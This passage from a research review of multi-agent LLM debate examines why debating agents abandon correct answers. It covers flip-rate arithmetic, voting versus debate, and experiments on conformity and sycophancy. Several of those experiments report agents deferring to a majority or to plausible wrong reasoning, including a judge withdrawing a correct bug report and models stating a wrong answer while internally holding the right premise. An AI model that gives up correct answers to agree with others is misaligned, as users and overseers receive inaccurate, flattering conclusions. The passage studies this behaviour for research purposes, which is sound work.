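*M3MAD-Bench* reports a manual review of 100 failed debates. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's false assumptions, which made this a more common problem than drift. In another 17, a correct answer came up but the system failed to select it. The remaining 18 include both debates that deteriorated through repetition or formatting problems and debates in which a correct agent gave in to the group.

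Drift could be a bigger problem for hypotheses than for exam questions, where the answer key would expose it as an error. Suppose the agents spend five rounds debating how to measure the length of a maths problem in the easy-to-hard training experiment. They might end up with a careful hypothesis about length that makes no prediction about the order of training. A reader who saw only the final hypothesis might find nothing wrong with it.

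### How flips produce a rise or a fall

A simple calculation shows why the same debate can help one group of agents and harm another. Let a be the share of answers that are correct. In each round, agents abandon a share h of the correct answers (harmful flips) and correct a share r of the wrong ones (helpful flips). The share of correct answers after the round is:

a′ = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

Accuracy stops changing when the two kinds of flip balance, which happens when ah = (1 − a)r. Solving for a gives the limit:

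a* = r / (r + h)

The following rates are invented for illustration. If h is 0.10 and r is 0.15, the limit is 0.15/0.25, or 60%. A group that starts at 45% improves and a group that starts at 75% gets worse, although their agents respond to criticism in exactly the same way:

| Round | Group starting at 45% | Group starting at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 75.0 |
| 1 | 48.8 | 71.3 |
| 2 | 51.6 | 68.4 |
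| 3 | 53.7 | 66.3 |
| 5 | 56.4 | 63.6 |
| 10 | 59.2 | 60.8 |

Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − h − r, which is 0.75 here. A group below the limit therefore keeps rising towards it without crossing it. Constant rates of this size can produce a plateau or a steady decline, but not a rise followed by a fall.

For accuracy to rise and then fall, the rates have to change. Suppose a group starts at 70%, and in the first round it corrects 40% of its wrong answers and abandons 5% of its correct ones. Accuracy rises to 78.5%. If the agents have now fixed the careless mistakes and only hard questions remain, the correction rate r might drop to 5% while the abandonment rate h stays the same. Accuracy then falls to 75.7% in the second round and 73.1% in the third. It falls because the agents can recognise few of their remaining errors, not because they have become more gullible.

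The calculation also shows why debate is most likely to lower accuracy on easy benchmarks. Accuracy rises only if r/h is greater than a/(1 − a). At 45% accuracy, the group improves even if agents are slightly more likely to abandon a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. At 75%, they must be more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a correct one. At 93.4%, where Lin, Ling and colleagues saw accuracy on their easy problems start to fall, they must be more than 14 times as likely. Lin, Ling and colleagues attribute the fall to "over-thinking", but a small, constant rate of harmful flips would have the same effect.

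Today's leading models answer most of these questions correctly, so their r/h would have to be higher still. These models may also be less likely to abandon a correct answer. Most of these experiments used small or older models, so they can't show which effect is larger.

Choi and colleagues measured how well debate would work without harmful flips. They used the answer key to lock each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which sets h to zero. After five rounds, Qwen's average was 83%, compared with 71% in a normal debate. Real systems can't use this method because it requires knowing the answers, but it shows how much accuracy the agents lost by abandoning correct answers. Sometimes the whole group loses the correct answer. *The Cost of Consensus* reports that the share of problems on which at least one of ten Ministral agents was right fell from 59.3% to 53.0% between the second and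 third rounds.

### Why a vote explains much of the gain

That calculation uses fixed flip rates, but in a real debate the rates depend on the other agents' answers. Choi and colleagues modeled this dependence and proved that, in their model, debate doesn't change the agents' expected accuracy.

In the model, every agent gives each possible answer a weight. Let w be the weight on the correct answer and W the total weight, so that the agent's belief in the correct answer is p = w/W. The agent picks its answer at random in proportion to the weights. It then reads m answers, which can include its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time it appears. If c of the m answers are correct, the new belief is:

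p′ = (w + c) / (W + m)

Suppose that the agents whose answers it reads have the same belief on average as it does. Each answer is then correct with an average probability of p, so the expected value of c is mp. Since w = pW, the expected new belief is:

E[p′] = (pW + mp) / (W + m) = p

An agent with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on the wrong ones has p = 0.6. Suppose it reads five answers. If three are correct, the expected number, its belief becomes (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 0.6. If four are correct, its belief rises to 0.7, and if only two are, it falls to 0.5. A single debate can raise or lower the belief, but the average change is zero. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

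Debate can lower a group's score even when the agents' average belief stays constant. Suppose five independent agents choose between two possible answers, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right 68% of the time, because the others can outvote one or two mistaken agents. If a debate then brings all five to the same answer without changing their average chance of being right, the vote is unanimous but right only 60% of the time. The group's accuracy falls by eight points although no agent has become less accurate, because five answers that always match carry no more information than one.

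Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost level from round to round, while the score after voting fell in most set-ups. Averaged over seven question sets, a single Llama agent scored 62.0%, a vote among five agents without debate scored 72.4%, and two rounds of debate followed by a vote scored 69.3%. For Qwen, the figures were 72.1%, 76.9% and 73.8%. For both models, debate did better than a single agent but worse than a vote without debate, which used a third as many responses.

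Choi and colleagues also prove that a large enough group of independent agents will almost certainly vote for the right answer if it is the most likely answer, even when its probability is below half. The guarantee requires more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the top two. With four options at 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, that is more than 100 agents. They separately analyze the small groups people actually use.

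The effect can be strong in a small group. In arithmetic, a single Qwen agent got 81% of the sums right, and a vote among five got 99%. There are many ways to get a sum wrong, so wrong answers seldom match, and two correct agents can be enough to win the vote. After three rounds of debate, however, the group's score was 67%, well below the single agent's. If the agents' beliefs had merely held steady, the score would not normally have dropped that far, so something the model leaves out must have drawn the agents towards wrong answers.

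### What the proof assumes

The result assumes that agents treat every answer they read as one vote, regardless of the reasons given. If correct arguments are more convincing than incorrect ones, debate can raise the average. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) extends the model by letting agents give more weight to confident answers. If agents are more confident when they are correct, the expected belief in the correct answer rises with each round. The same paper shows that starting with more varied answers also helps because the correct answer is more likely to be among them, but the exchange itself still adds nothing on average.

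In Lin, Ling and colleagues' planning problems, agents can tell good answers from bad ones to some extent by running their code. On one hard set, both teams started out wrong on 34% of the problems and exactly one was right on 30%, so both were right on the other 36%. The average team was therefore right on 36 + 15 = 51% of the problems. If debate had brought the teams to agreement without changing that average, they would have scored about 51%, but they scored 70%. They reached the right answer on 26 of the 30 percentage points where only one team had been right, and on 8 of the 34 where both had been wrong.

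A judge that could only choose between the two original answers scored at most 59%, because it failed whenever both were wrong. The teams also kept the right answer on every problem that both agents had initially solved, probably because a debate ends as soon as their results match. These results show that debate can do more than a vote or a selector when the agents have an outside check.

Several of the model's assumptions fail for open-ended hypotheses, so the constant average is not a reason to expect criticism of a hypothesis to be useless. The model requires a fixed list of possible answers, one of them correct, but a proposer and a critic can arrive at a hypothesis that neither had in mind at the start, and several of their ideas may be worth testing. The basic proof also assumes that agents hold similar beliefs on average. Choi and colleagues have a version for agents that differ,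 in which a measure of the group's combined belief stays constant. But a critic in a research system has different instructions from the proposer and sometimes different data, so its objection can add information the proposer lacked.

Debate won't necessarily help just because these assumptions fail. It improves a hypothesis on average only if good objections persuade the agents more often than bad ones do. Running the code helps with this in the planning problems. Weighting by confidence would require agents to be more confident in ideas that will work, which is risky to assume because LLM judges agree only weakly with scientists.

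Choi and colleagues suggest that their model could cover open-ended tasks if similar responses counted as votes for the same answer. They also tested debate on summaries of news articles, scored by how many words each summary shared with a reference version. The best single agent scored 27.6, and the best debater scored 26.9, 27.7 and 28.3 after one, two and three rounds. A second measure of overlap showed no steady trend. Unlike a new hypothesis, though, a summary can be checked against a source text and compared with a reference. If ten agents propose similar hypotheses, the similarity shows which idea comes to them most easily and may be a poor guide to which is true.

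### Extra rounds for hypotheses and plans

A few experiments with research agents have varied the number of rounds before implementation, but none clearly shows how additional rounds affect quality. Sci-Mind's scores levelled off after a few revisions, but the debating agents assigned those scores themselves. Ueda and colleagues found that three rounds of self-revision did no better overall than one, but their experiment used only a single agent.

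In *INDIBATOR* (2026), agents debate which molecules to propose as inhibitors of JNK3, an enzyme. The system had to produce 1,000 candidates in total, so as the group grew from 5 agents to 50, the debate shrank to a single round. Ordinary debaters then proposed worse molecules, which *INDIBATOR* attributes to the lost rounds. Agents with distinct scientific backgrounds did better in larger groups, apparently because their first proposals were already varied. If that explanation is right, extra rounds mainly help agents that start out too similar. But the experiment changed the number of agents and rounds together, so it can't separate their effects.

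*MADRA* (2025), an experiment on household robots, blames groupthink more directly. Its agents debate whether a task is dangerous before a robot carries it out, and another agent scores their arguments. Over the first two rounds, the debaters rejected many more of the unsafe tasks and fewer of the safe ones, and 95% of debates reached agreement within three rounds. Without the scoring agent, the results swung from round to round and performance was about 5% lower. *MADRA* attributes this to a herd mentality, in which the agents joined the majority. That is plausible, but removing the scores also removed information the agents could have used, and lower performance alone does not show that they were copying one another. The tasks also had known answers, unlike a new hypothesis.

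A direct test would be to save the hypothesis after every round of the same debates, rewrite all the versions in one format, and have both the critic and scientists who had not seen the discussion rate them, with the scientists seeing them in random order. If both sets of ratings levelled off after the first exchange, further rounds would cost money without improving the hypothesis. If the critic's ratings kept rising while the scientists' ratings stayed level or fell, the later rounds would be producing a consensus over-fitted to the critic.

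## Why do agents give up correct answers under consensus pressure?

An agent may change its answer during a debate for four reasons. It may read a good argument that exposes a mistake. It may defer to the majority, whatever the majority's reasons. It may accept an argument that is persuasive but wrong. Or the change may be random, because language models often give a different answer when asked the same question again. All four cases look much the same in a transcript, where the agent gives one answer, reads some messages and then gives another.

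Experiments separate these causes by controlling what the agent reads before it answers again.

| What the agent reads | What can change its answer |
|---|---|
| Only its own first answer | Instability |
| The other agents' answers, without reasons | Instability and deference |
| Random answers presented as other agents' answers | Instability and deference |
| The other agents' answers and reasons | All four causes |

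Instability here includes any change an agent makes alone, whether from reconsidering or from random variation. Comparing the agents' answers with an answer key then shows whether the arguments moved them towards the right answer or away from it.

### Answers that change without a debate

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of them. On 1,040 of those questions, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: after seeing only its own answer, after also seeing the others' answers, and after also seeing their reasons. With five copies per question, this produced 5,200 cases.

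In 37% of the cases, the agent changed its answer without seeing any other agent's. In the other 3,277 cases, it kept its answer when it saw no others, so these cases can show the influence of other agents. In 960 of them (29.3%), the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing only the other agents' answers, without their reasons. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. In another 487, it switched only after reading the reasons.

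| When the agent changed its answer | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| After seeing the others' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after reading their reasons | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Helpful flips outnumber harmful ones in the top row mainly because the questions were hard and only 37% of the first answers were correct. Agents reconsidering alone abandoned about 24% of their correct answers and corrected about 22% of their wrong ones.

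The bottom row covers agents that had kept their answers after a second look and after seeing the others' answers. Reading the others' reasons then led slightly more of them to a wrong answer than to a correct one, although chance could explain a gap of 20. Good arguments could still be useful, because the agents they would have convinced may already have switched when they saw the answers those arguments supported.

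The reasons helped individual agents a little. On the questions where the copies had disagreed, individual accuracy was 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after a full exchange. But majority-vote accuracy across all 4,900 questions was 77.35% in both conditions, because the full exchange corrected 107 group answers but made another 107 wrong, compared with reconsidering alone. The full exchange also used 57% more tokens.

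How often an agent changes its answer without input from other agents depends heavily on the model and the prompt. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers in the control and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Copies of Qwen3-Plus would therefore change many of their answers in a debate even if they ignored one another. In a separate test, GPT-4o agents changed 8.8% of their answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

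The control doesn't fully rule out random changes. An agent that keeps its answer in one trial may still change it at random in the next, so some of the 960 conforming agents may have switched to another agent's answer by chance. Repeating the control several times would show how many.

### Following the majority

Deferring to a majority can be sensible. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each agent is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If one agent answers A and four answer B, the odds in favour of B are (0.7/0.3)^(4−1), or about 12.7 to 1, so the lone agent should switch. But if the four agents always make the same mistakes, their four answers count as only one. The odds are then 1 to 1, and the lone agent has no reason to prefer either answer. Copies of one model are somewhere between these extremes, so an agent that treats their answers as independent will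 defer too readily.

In the GPT-4o experiment, the number of agents giving an answer was some guide to whether it was correct. After adjusting for how many others shared an agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that agents shown only the others' answers adopted a correct one 33% of the time when it was available, and abandoned their own correct answer for a wrong one about 24% of the time. But agents were usually right only when at least two of the four others were. When Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control how many others were correct, agents were right 5.6% of the time with none correct, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

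Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, studied the same process in a panel of seven LLM judges from seven companies. The judges decided whether each of 600 short programs was correct, and Shu checked their verdicts by running the programs against full sets of tests. In round 0, the judges voted without seeing the others' verdicts. In each of the next three rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of the reasoning behind each one.

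The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange, then to 98.6% and 99.3%. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. In one case, a judge correctly found a bug but then withdrew its objection, writing that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

These figures cover only 291 of the 600 programs, because Shu dropped a program whenever a judge's response contained no readable verdict. One judge was involved in 256 of the 277 cases lost in the first exchange. The dropped programs were more contested from the start. In round 0, the panel had split four to three on 31.1% of them but on only 3.7% of the ones that remained. Comparing all 600 programs before the exchange with the survivors afterwards would have shown unanimity rising from 25.0% to 93.8%, which overstates the effect by about 13 points. Shu therefore compared the same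 291 programs in every round, which corrects the comparison but leaves a sample of fairly easy cases.

To find out what had caused the jump, Shu repeated the first exchange under different conditions. In the fake-verdict condition, a random draw replaced each real verdict. It came out as "correct" 82% of the time, matching the panel's real rate, whatever the program was like. A stock sentence served as the reasoning. On the 280 programs that had readable verdicts in every condition, the results were:

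| What the judges saw | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First vote, nothing shown | 43.2% |
| Request for a second look, no other verdicts | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| Real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

A second look alone produced four-fifths of the rise in unanimous verdicts. It made the verdicts unanimous on another 113 programs, while showing the judges the real verdicts added 17 and including the reasons added 12. Most of the agreement would therefore have formed even if the judges had never read one another's work.

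Shu also found that 89.5% of the changes in the fake-verdict condition went towards the majority of the random verdicts. This is weaker evidence of deference than it seems. Each fake verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so the majority of six would be "correct" about 99% of the time, excluding ties. The judges may have drifted towards "correct" as they might on any second look.

In round 0, 16 of the panel's 24 errors were on split votes. By round 3, all 22 remaining errors were unanimous, and Shu argues that debate destroyed a useful warning. Split votes were only a weak warning in the 291 retained cases, where the panel was wrong on about 9% of them and 7% of unanimous votes. Narrow splits were a much stronger warning in the full set of 600, where the majority was right on only 65.3% of four-to-three votes and 85.5% of all others. They are therefore worth recording before agents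 see one another's answers, since they will probably disappear afterwards.

### Persuasive but wrong

To test the effect of bad arguments, Hao and colleagues gave each agent a message from one peer supporting a wrong answer. They varied only how the peer presented that answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent adopted the wrong answer.

| Message from the peer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
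|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| General text that doesn't address the problem | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The rates are high partly because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed to give up a correct answer after reading others' reasons, so the differences between the rows are more informative. Empty text made GPT-4o more likely to accept the wrong answer, as if any explanation were better than none, but made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to accept it. Plausible reasoning about the actual question misled all three models more than empty text did.

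The plausible reasoning was also about 100 tokens longer than the empty text, so length may explain some of the effect. The experiment didn't include a matching set of correct arguments, so it can't show whether sound reasoning persuades agents more often than plausible but wrong reasoning. Testing that would require pairs of arguments of similar length and style, one for the right answer and one for a wrong one.

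### More agreement, lower accuracy

*The Cost of Consensus* compares debate with isolated revision and with a distraction. Each team consisted of ten copies of one of three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters). The teams answered hard maths problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and college-level exam questions in subjects such as physics and formal logic. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice, making three rounds in total. A vote decided the final answer.

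In the debate condition, each agent saw the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and short explanations. In isolated self-revision, it saw only its own previous answer. In the third condition, it saw other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, which controls for the effect of a longer prompt. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and task | One answer | Debate | Self-revision | Unrelated text |
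|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Ministral, maths | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama, maths | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen, exam questions | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral, exam questions | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama, exam questions | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Self-revision beat debate in all six comparisons, although the two gaps for Llama could be due to chance. Showing agents reasoning about an unrelated problem beat debate in five of the six. If agents had been learning from one another's solutions, those solutions should have helped more than the unrelated reasoning. The agents may have picked up useful arithmetic steps from the unrelated text, which was still coherent, but that would not explain why relevant solutions did worse.

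Qwen's results on the exam questions show that agreement can be misleading. After debate, an average of 90.1% of the agents backed the team's most popular answer, but the team was right on only 60.7% of the questions. With self-revision, agreement was lower (81.7%) and accuracy was higher (66.7%). At least one debating agent still had the right answer on 74.3% of the questions, so the team often voted against it.

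The agents could not rely on confidence to decide which answer to keep. Qwen's debaters reported an average confidence of 95%, and those with correct answers were only 1.4 points more confident than those with wrong ones. After self-revision, the difference was 4.2 points. Giving more weight to confident debaters would therefore have done little to favor correct answers.

*The Cost of Consensus* attributes these results largely to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy. Its main evidence is that agents often adopted the most common answer from the previous round, at rates of up to 85.5% for Qwen. On the maths problems, the rate was almost as high when agents saw two others (69.4%) as when they saw nine (73.4%). But this measure doesn't distinguish agents that deferred from those that found the argument convincing or reached the same answer by reworking the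 problem.

Ministral's collapse on the maths problems probably had a cause other than conformity. Self-revision but not debate solved 33.3% of the problems, debate but not self-revision solved 5.7%, both solved 15.0% and neither solved 46.0%. On the problems that only self-revision solved, an average of 4.8 of the ten debaters had started with the right answer. In 56% of these cases a majority had, so an agent that followed the majority would have kept the right answer. Agreement was also lower with debate than with self-revision, at 42.3% compared with 55.2%, whereas conformity would have raised it.

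The likely cause is a limit of 350 tokens per response. Reading other agents' solutions made Ministral write longer explanations, which could hit the limit before reaching a final answer. In early tests on the exam questions, the same limit made 82.2% of its answers unreadable. The researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for those questions but kept it at 350 for maths. The 33.3% figure therefore can't be used to measure how many correct answers Ministral gave up under social pressure. On the exam questions, where it had more space, debate scored only 3.3 points below self-revision.

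The models' small size also limits the conclusions. In a preliminary test with a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, agents adopted the most common answer even more often, 95.4% of the time. That model is still far smaller than a leading model, and agents using a more capable model might be following a majority that is right more often.

### When the stronger models are in the majority

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested whether a majority of stronger models protects a group from a weak member. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two exchanges.

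| Group | Task | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | Commonsense | 74.6 | 72.4 |
| | MMLU exam questions | 82.8 | 80.8 |
| | School maths | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | Commonsense | 58.2 | 50.2 |
| | MMLU exam questions | 51.8 | 43.6 |
| | School maths | 82.6 | 75.8 |
| One of each | Commonsense | 66.6 | 65.4 |
| | MMLU exam questions | 57.8 | 63.4 |
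| | School maths | 86.8 | 90.2 |

Two copies of GPT-4o-mini lost a little accuracy on every task, but the standard errors are one to three points, so each loss could be noise. The losses for the two Llamas are too large to dismiss as noise. The group with one of each model was more accurate after debate on two of the three tasks, so a weak member doesn't always lower a group's accuracy.

Accuracy fell most consistently after debate on commonsense questions, dropping in all ten groups that Wynn and colleagues tested, including groups of identical models. One of these questions asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating". An agent can make a reasonable case for several of them. An arithmetic error is much easier to expose, which may be why debate sometimes helped with maths.

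Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues see this as a sign of social influence, which is plausible. But correct agents are also more likely to be alone on hard questions, where they may have been less sure of their answers to begin with.

In a further test, agents were told that they would receive a payoff for every correct answer and should maximise it. Harmful flips did not fall significantly, and in many cases they became more frequent. If the agents had known the right answer and given it up only to be agreeable, this instruction should have helped. The lack of improvement suggests that they often couldn't tell which answer was right, although one instruction in a prompt may also be too weak to change behaviour learned in training.

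### How closely sycophancy tracks lost answers

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tried to measure sycophancy directly in debates between Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B agents. They used three measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Disagreement collapse rate | Among debates that begin in disagreement with at least one agent correct, the share that do not end with every agent correct |
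| Negative agreement rate | How often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement |
| Sycophancy score | A rating from 0 to 100, given by GPT-5-mini, of how far an agent echoes others instead of reasoning independently |

The collapse rate reached 86% for pairs of Llama agents on commonsense questions. This rate includes debates that remained unresolved as well as those that ended in a shared mistake.

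Across the set-ups for commonsense questions, the sycophancy score and the negative agreement rate had a correlation of 0.902, so agents that abandoned correct answers more often were almost always the ones that GPT-5-mini rated as more sycophantic. But the two measures partly describe the same event. GPT-5-mini reads the dialogue with instructions to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, so an agent that gives up a correct answer to join another agent raises both numbers. A correlation with sycophancy measured in a separate test before the debate would be much better evidence that sycophancy causes agents to give up correct answers.

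Yao, Shang and colleagues also manipulated agreeableness, which comes closer to testing the cause. They wrote eight versions of the agents' instructions, from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony first. For pairs of Qwen agents, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% across 45 combinations and was lowest when both were peacemakers. For mixed-model pairs, it ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% and was highest when both were troublemakers. Agreeable instructions seemed to lower accuracy, but the range was only two or three points, and some spread would appear by chance among so many combinations.

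An agent may also change what it states without losing the information behind its original answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models to complete facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Answering requires identifying the country as Spain, which nobody in the transcript mentions. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The share of agents that gave in was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

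Ni and Zou examined the models' internal activity with a tool that translates it into the words a model is close to producing. Among agents that had given in, the original intermediate step still appeared in the top 100 words more often than an unrelated one, by 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 22 for the larger Qwen and 24 for Gemma, but only 3 for Llama. This shows that a model can still work out "Spain" while it writes "Rome". It does not show that the model believes one answer and says another, and Ni and Zou call what they found a premise rather than a belief.

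In the study's most surprising result, hiding Qwen3.5-4B's own first answer raised the share of questions on which it gave in from 8% to 89%. Seeing that answer in the transcript apparently anchored the model. Without it, the model may have been continuing a pattern in the text, where three speakers in a row had named the same city, more than responding to group pressure.

### Does training make models agreeable?

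Many researchers trace sycophancy to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If people prefer responses that agree with them, the model may learn to agree. *The Cost of Consensus* relies on this explanation, but it tested only finished models, so it cannot show where the behaviour began. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the earlier evidence that this training strengthens sycophancy is mostly observational and does not clearly separate possible causes.

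Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested the explanation by comparing 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training. They began with base models, which have only learned to predict text, and followed them through the later training that turns them into assistants.

Counting changed answers would not have been enough, because a model can resist a suggestion either by giving it little weight or by being very sure of its own answer. They therefore measured the model's initial lead and the effect of the suggestion separately. If p₀ is a probability before the suggestion and p₁ is the probability after it, then:

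lead = log p₀(own answer) − log p₀(suggested answer)

push = lead − [log p₁(own answer) − log p₁(suggested answer)]

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%. Its lead is log(60/20), or about 1.1, so a push of 1.4 is enough to change the answer. If later training changes those probabilities to 90% and 5%, the lead becomes log(90/5), or about 2.9, and the same push no longer changes the answer. The model then looks more independent, although the suggestion affects it just as strongly as before.

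With this method, Yao, Parihar and colleagues found that deferring to claims and giving way to bare objections have different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in its prompt and gave a professor's claim more weight than one from an unreliable source. This must come from learning to predict text, in which professors are presumably right more often. But base models largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. Every version with later training gave way to such objections more often than its base model. When the objection named another answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

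So the training explanation is at least partly right. A debate prompt combines both situations, since it contains claims from other agents and, in effect, an objection to the agent's own earlier answer. Different training might make agents less likely to back down when another agent objects, but it probably would not remove their tendency to treat a stated answer as evidence. These experiments used one speaker at a time and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they do not show how much each behaviour contributes when several agents disagree with one.

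### Do newer models still give way?

In the closest test on frontier models from 2026, agents changed their minds too little, if anything. Qian ran debates among three GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. The models discussed 50 survey questions about social and political opinions, in groups of two or three. Each reply had a separate instruction to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

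Agents told to be friendly expressed strong agreement with 71–96% of the messages they answered, compared with only 10–19% for agents told to be hostile. But agents rarely changed their own positions, and at the end of a debate they still chose their original option in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons.

Those figures overstate the agents' independence, because many of them agreed from the start and had nothing to give up. In a stricter test, Qian secretly told one agent to oppose the other's central conclusion. The other agent changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. After a challenge, Qwen3.8-27B also usually lowered its rating of its own earlier statement from "completely agree" to "mostly agree", while Inkling seldom changed its rating.

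These studies do not yet show that newer models have outgrown consensus pressure. Each agent in the stricter test faced only one opponent, and a single opponent changed at most 10% of answers even in Ni and Zou's experiment with much smaller models. The stricter test also asked for opinions, so nobody could tell whether an agent was right to hold its position. None of these studies tests whether a leading model keeps an initially correct answer when a unanimous group gives a wrong one. That experiment would be the most useful for deciding how far the older results still apply.

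### Giving up a good hypothesis

Without an answer key, a harmful change of position in a debate over a research hypothesis can look like progress. If a proposer drops a sound idea after criticism, a reader of the transcript sees only an agent responding willingly to feedback.

Agents may also give up open-ended answers more easily than multiple-choice ones. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open models against groups that unanimously gave a wrong answer. The models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but 71.0% when they had to recall a fact in their own words. The two sets of questions differed in more than format, so format may not explain the whole gap. An agent proposing a hypothesis has even less reason to resist the group than a model recalling a fact, because it can't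 know that its hypothesis is correct.

However, most hypothesis debates have one to three critics, not nine, and those critics usually have different instructions from the proposer. The pressure may come more from the procedure than from the number of critics, as in Sci-Mind, where the Theorist has to satisfy a single critic.

Researchers can still use most of the controls from these experiments without an answer key. With the easy-to-hard training hypothesis, for example, one copy of the proposer could revise the hypothesis alone, another could be told only that the critic rejects it, and a third could read the full criticism. If all three drop the hypothesis equally often, the critic's reasons didn't affect that decision.

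The proposer's judgement can be tested too, using objections whose quality researchers can check. A sound objection might point out that the easy problems are also shorter, when the data confirm it. An unsound one might make the same complaint about a data set in which every problem has the same length. The useful quantity is the difference:

D = P(revise | sound objection) − P(revise | unsound objection)

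A proposer that revises after 80% of sound objections and 75% of unsound ones has a D of only 5 points and mostly gives way to whoever criticises it. One that revises after 80% of sound objections and 20% of unsound ones has a D of 60 points and is responding to their content. A proposer that almost never revises will also have a D near zero, as some of Qian's agents might. D distinguishes a proposer that weighs criticism from one that merely accepts or ignores it, but it doesn't measure whether the final hypothesis is true.

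## Does debate narrow the range of hypotheses?

Debate often makes the final ideas from separate runs more alike, but the size of the effect varies widely between experiments. In the most direct test, five rounds of debate reduced variety by about 8% and raised quality scores considerably. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many hypotheses a team can test and how well it can recognise the best one.

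### Why variety matters when only the best result counts

A team that tests many hypotheses and keeps whichever works needs at least one success. If n hypotheses succeed or fail independently, each with probability p, then:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five independent hypotheses each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Suppose debate raises each hypothesis's chance to 30% but turns the five into near-copies that rest on the same assumption. Exact copies would all succeed or all fail, so the chance of at least one success would be 30%. If the five succeed or fail together 90% of the time and are independent otherwise, the chance is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.7⁵), or about 35%. The debated hypotheses are better on average, with 1.5 expected successes instead of 1, but the team is about half as likely to find one that works.

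The debate would still be worthwhile if it left enough variety among the hypotheses. If each has a 30% chance, the team needs the equivalent of about 3.1 independent hypotheses to get back to 67%. A team that can run only one test should take the 30% idea.

The same trade-off applies when quality is a matter of degree. Suppose nine independent proposals have an average quality of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, while nine debated ones average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Testing all nine and keeping the best gives 5 + 1.49 × 1 = 6.49 without debate and 5.5 + 1.49 × 0.5 = 6.24 with it, so debate lowers the best result even though it raises the average. But if an LLM judge picks the winner, and its ratings correlate with quality at only 0.35 in the varied pool, the expected quality of its choice is 5.52 without debate. If its rating errors are the same size in the debated pool, the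 expected quality is 5.64 with debate. Variety therefore helps most when a system can identify its best idea, usually by testing.

A team can't recover lost variety later because the first ideas limit what the rest of the system can search, as *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* points out. People who write with AI help face a similar problem. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another.

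### Quality rises while variety falls

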